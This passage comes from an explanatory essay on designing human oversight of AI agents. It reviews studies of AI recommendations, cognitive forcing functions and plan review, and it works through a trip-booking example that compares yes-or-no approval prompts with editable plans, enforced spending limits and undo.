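But few people would use an agent that was wrong half the time. If people kept behaving as they did here, showing the model's answer would lead to fewer mistakes than hiding it once the model was right about 76% of the time. The threshold could be lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one. With a model that is right 95% of the time, hiding the answer would make people miss about six correct answers for every error it prevented. Hiding it could still be worthwhile if the errors were severe, such as wiping a database.

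Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high. Pilots likewise had misleading evidence when they checked a bad route against the forecast that had produced it.

#### A lower bar for saying yes

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examined how much evidence people want before they say yes. The 290 participants decided whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got no help. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without further information, that was right 70% of the time. A third group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

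Overall accuracy didn't differ clearly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. The measure is

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

where Z converts a rate into standard deviations, and a lower c means a readier yes. Without help, c was about 1.16. It fell by 0.34 when a recommendation came with an explanation and by 0.19 when it came alone. With evidence only it fell by 0.09, which could be chance.

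The largest shift lowered c from 1.16 to 0.82. If someone's average reaction to a real theme is one standard deviation stronger than to a false one, that shift raises the share of real themes they accept from 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 9%. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but the unaided participants were very reluctant to say yes, so the shift also brought them closer to neutral. Whether it is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Nearly doubling the false acceptances would be serious for someone reviewing dangerous commands.

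Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task shifted as much as the rest. But the participants were members of the public, and professionals may behave differently.

In this experiment, people who explored the evidence spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Over 300 prompts a day, that difference would add more than an hour and a half, which fits Miller's restriction to infrequent decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

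Another advantage of the house-price task was that low, medium and high covered every possible answer, whereas an agent's proposed actions don't cover every possible action. If an agent presents evidence on three ways to free up disk space, the person sees nothing about a fourth. Prudence would discuss the fourth if asked, but the person would have to think of it first.

### Answering before the machine does

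A designer can keep the recommendation but make people think before they use it. Researchers call these methods *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with an AI that gave advice about food. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

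The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. The simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

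When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by having an AI. It made no clear difference to accuracy across all meals. The figures imply that people with cognitive forcing were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw its advice immediately. They trusted the AI a little less whether it was right or wrong.

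The three devices didn't differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a delay. People also generally liked a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong. The benefit was clearer for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. For the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

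Answering before the machine does is harder when the answer is a plan, because the person would have to write one themselves, as Pritchett's pilots did with the aid that only checked their work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking people questions about the machine's plan instead. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans, and drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

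The group that looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than the "what if" group, but not clearly fewer than the group with no questions. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, though it didn't make them measurably more accurate.

The accuracy results are puzzling. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw averages, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, its odds of being accurate were less than half those of the group with no questions. Faulty plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones in the model, while the raw figures show the opposite. If the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped in the model, that would explain both reversals, but this is a guess. Until someone resolves the discrepancy or repeats the experiment, the results give little reason to add such questions to an agent's plans.

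### Stages, interruptions and undo

People who judge a plan better beforehand will still miss some mistakes. If each of seven steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 30%. Someone who checks the work after step 4 can catch an early mistake before the last three steps build on it. Kumar and colleagues' prototype had a button for running only the first few steps, and six of the 24 participants used it.

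A person who approves one step at a time may never compare whole plans, like Layton's pilot who chose his route leg by leg. The Excel prototype partly avoids this problem by showing the whole plan before the first step runs.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that also allows interruptions. Its agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The user edits and accepts a plan, then watches the agent work in a browser window. The user can pause the agent at any moment, take over the browser and hand it back. In one example, an employee has the agent book a shuttle to work, interrupts it to pick a different seat, and approves the booking.

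The agent can interrupt the user too. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to minimize these interruptions, so they told the agent to ask for clarification or help only after other attempts had failed. They settled on this rule by trying the system out, because there is no clear signal for when an interruption is worthwhile. The rule suits cases where the agent gets stuck, but it doesn't prompt the agent to ask for help when it has made a mistake without detecting it.

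The user then has to notice the mistake, and the same prototype encourages them to look elsewhere. While the agent books the shuttle, the employee starts a second session to summarise research papers. Suppose someone has five sessions running and looks at each for 10 seconds in turn. If an agent spends 10 seconds on a wrong purchase, the user has a 40% chance of seeing any of it, and may see only the last second. Mozannar and colleagues accept that people's ability to oversee many agents is the main limit on working this way. Their prototype also requires approval for high-stakes actions, which doesn't depend on the user watching at the right moment.

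Undo doesn't depend on that either, since the person can reverse a mistake they discover an hour later. But it works only for some actions. A program can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't take back an email that someone has read. An agent could therefore go ahead with reversible actions and wait for approval of irreversible ones, provided it can tell them apart.

### Booking a trip two ways

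Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange their trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent shows the prompt "Book flight and hotel for €640?" with two buttons, "allow" and "deny".

Suppose an agent asks a person to allow or deny a trip booking. The prompt doesn't show that the flight leaves at 6:10 in the morning, that the hotel is nine kilometres from the conference, or that neither is refundable. If the person denies the booking, they have no trip and don't know what the agent will propose next. So they allow it, and get a flight time, hotel and refund terms they would have changed.

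In the second version, the agent begins by asking about times, location and budget. The person wants to leave after 8:00, stay within two kilometres of the conference and pay no more than €700. The agent then shows a plan:

1. Find flights and hotels within these limits.
2. Show the three best combinations.
3. Book the one the person picks.
4. Send a summary with the cancellation deadline.

The person adds an extra night to step 1, which the agent couldn't have known they wanted. They run the first two steps, pick a combination, approve the payment and briefly take over the browser to choose a seat.

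| What happens | Yes-or-no prompt | Editable plan with limits and undo |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest flight leaves at 6:10 | The person may not find out until later | The time limit excludes it |
| The person wants an extra night | They have to refuse and explain | They add it to the plan |
| The price rises to €730 before payment | The booking may go through anyway | The payment fails |
| The conference moves to another week | The money is gone | They cancel before the deadline |

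The effectiveness of the third row depends on how the limit is enforced. If the €700 limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can misread or forget it. A payment card with a €700 limit will decline a charge that exceeds it. A limit that only triggers another prompt would be weaker, because people who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment approved most of the overreach when prompted.

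The second version might take four minutes instead of ten seconds. That seems reasonable for a trip, but not for each of 300 commands a day.

Being able to undo a booking can also cost money. Suppose the refundable booking costs €680 instead of €640. It saves money overall if the person cancels more than about 6% of such trips before the deadline. If one trip in ten is wrong and they notice half of those in time, they cancel 5%, and the cheaper booking is slightly better. If they notice 80% of the wrong trips in time, they cancel 8%, and the refundable booking is worth the extra €40. Reading the summary in step 4 could help them notice that many.
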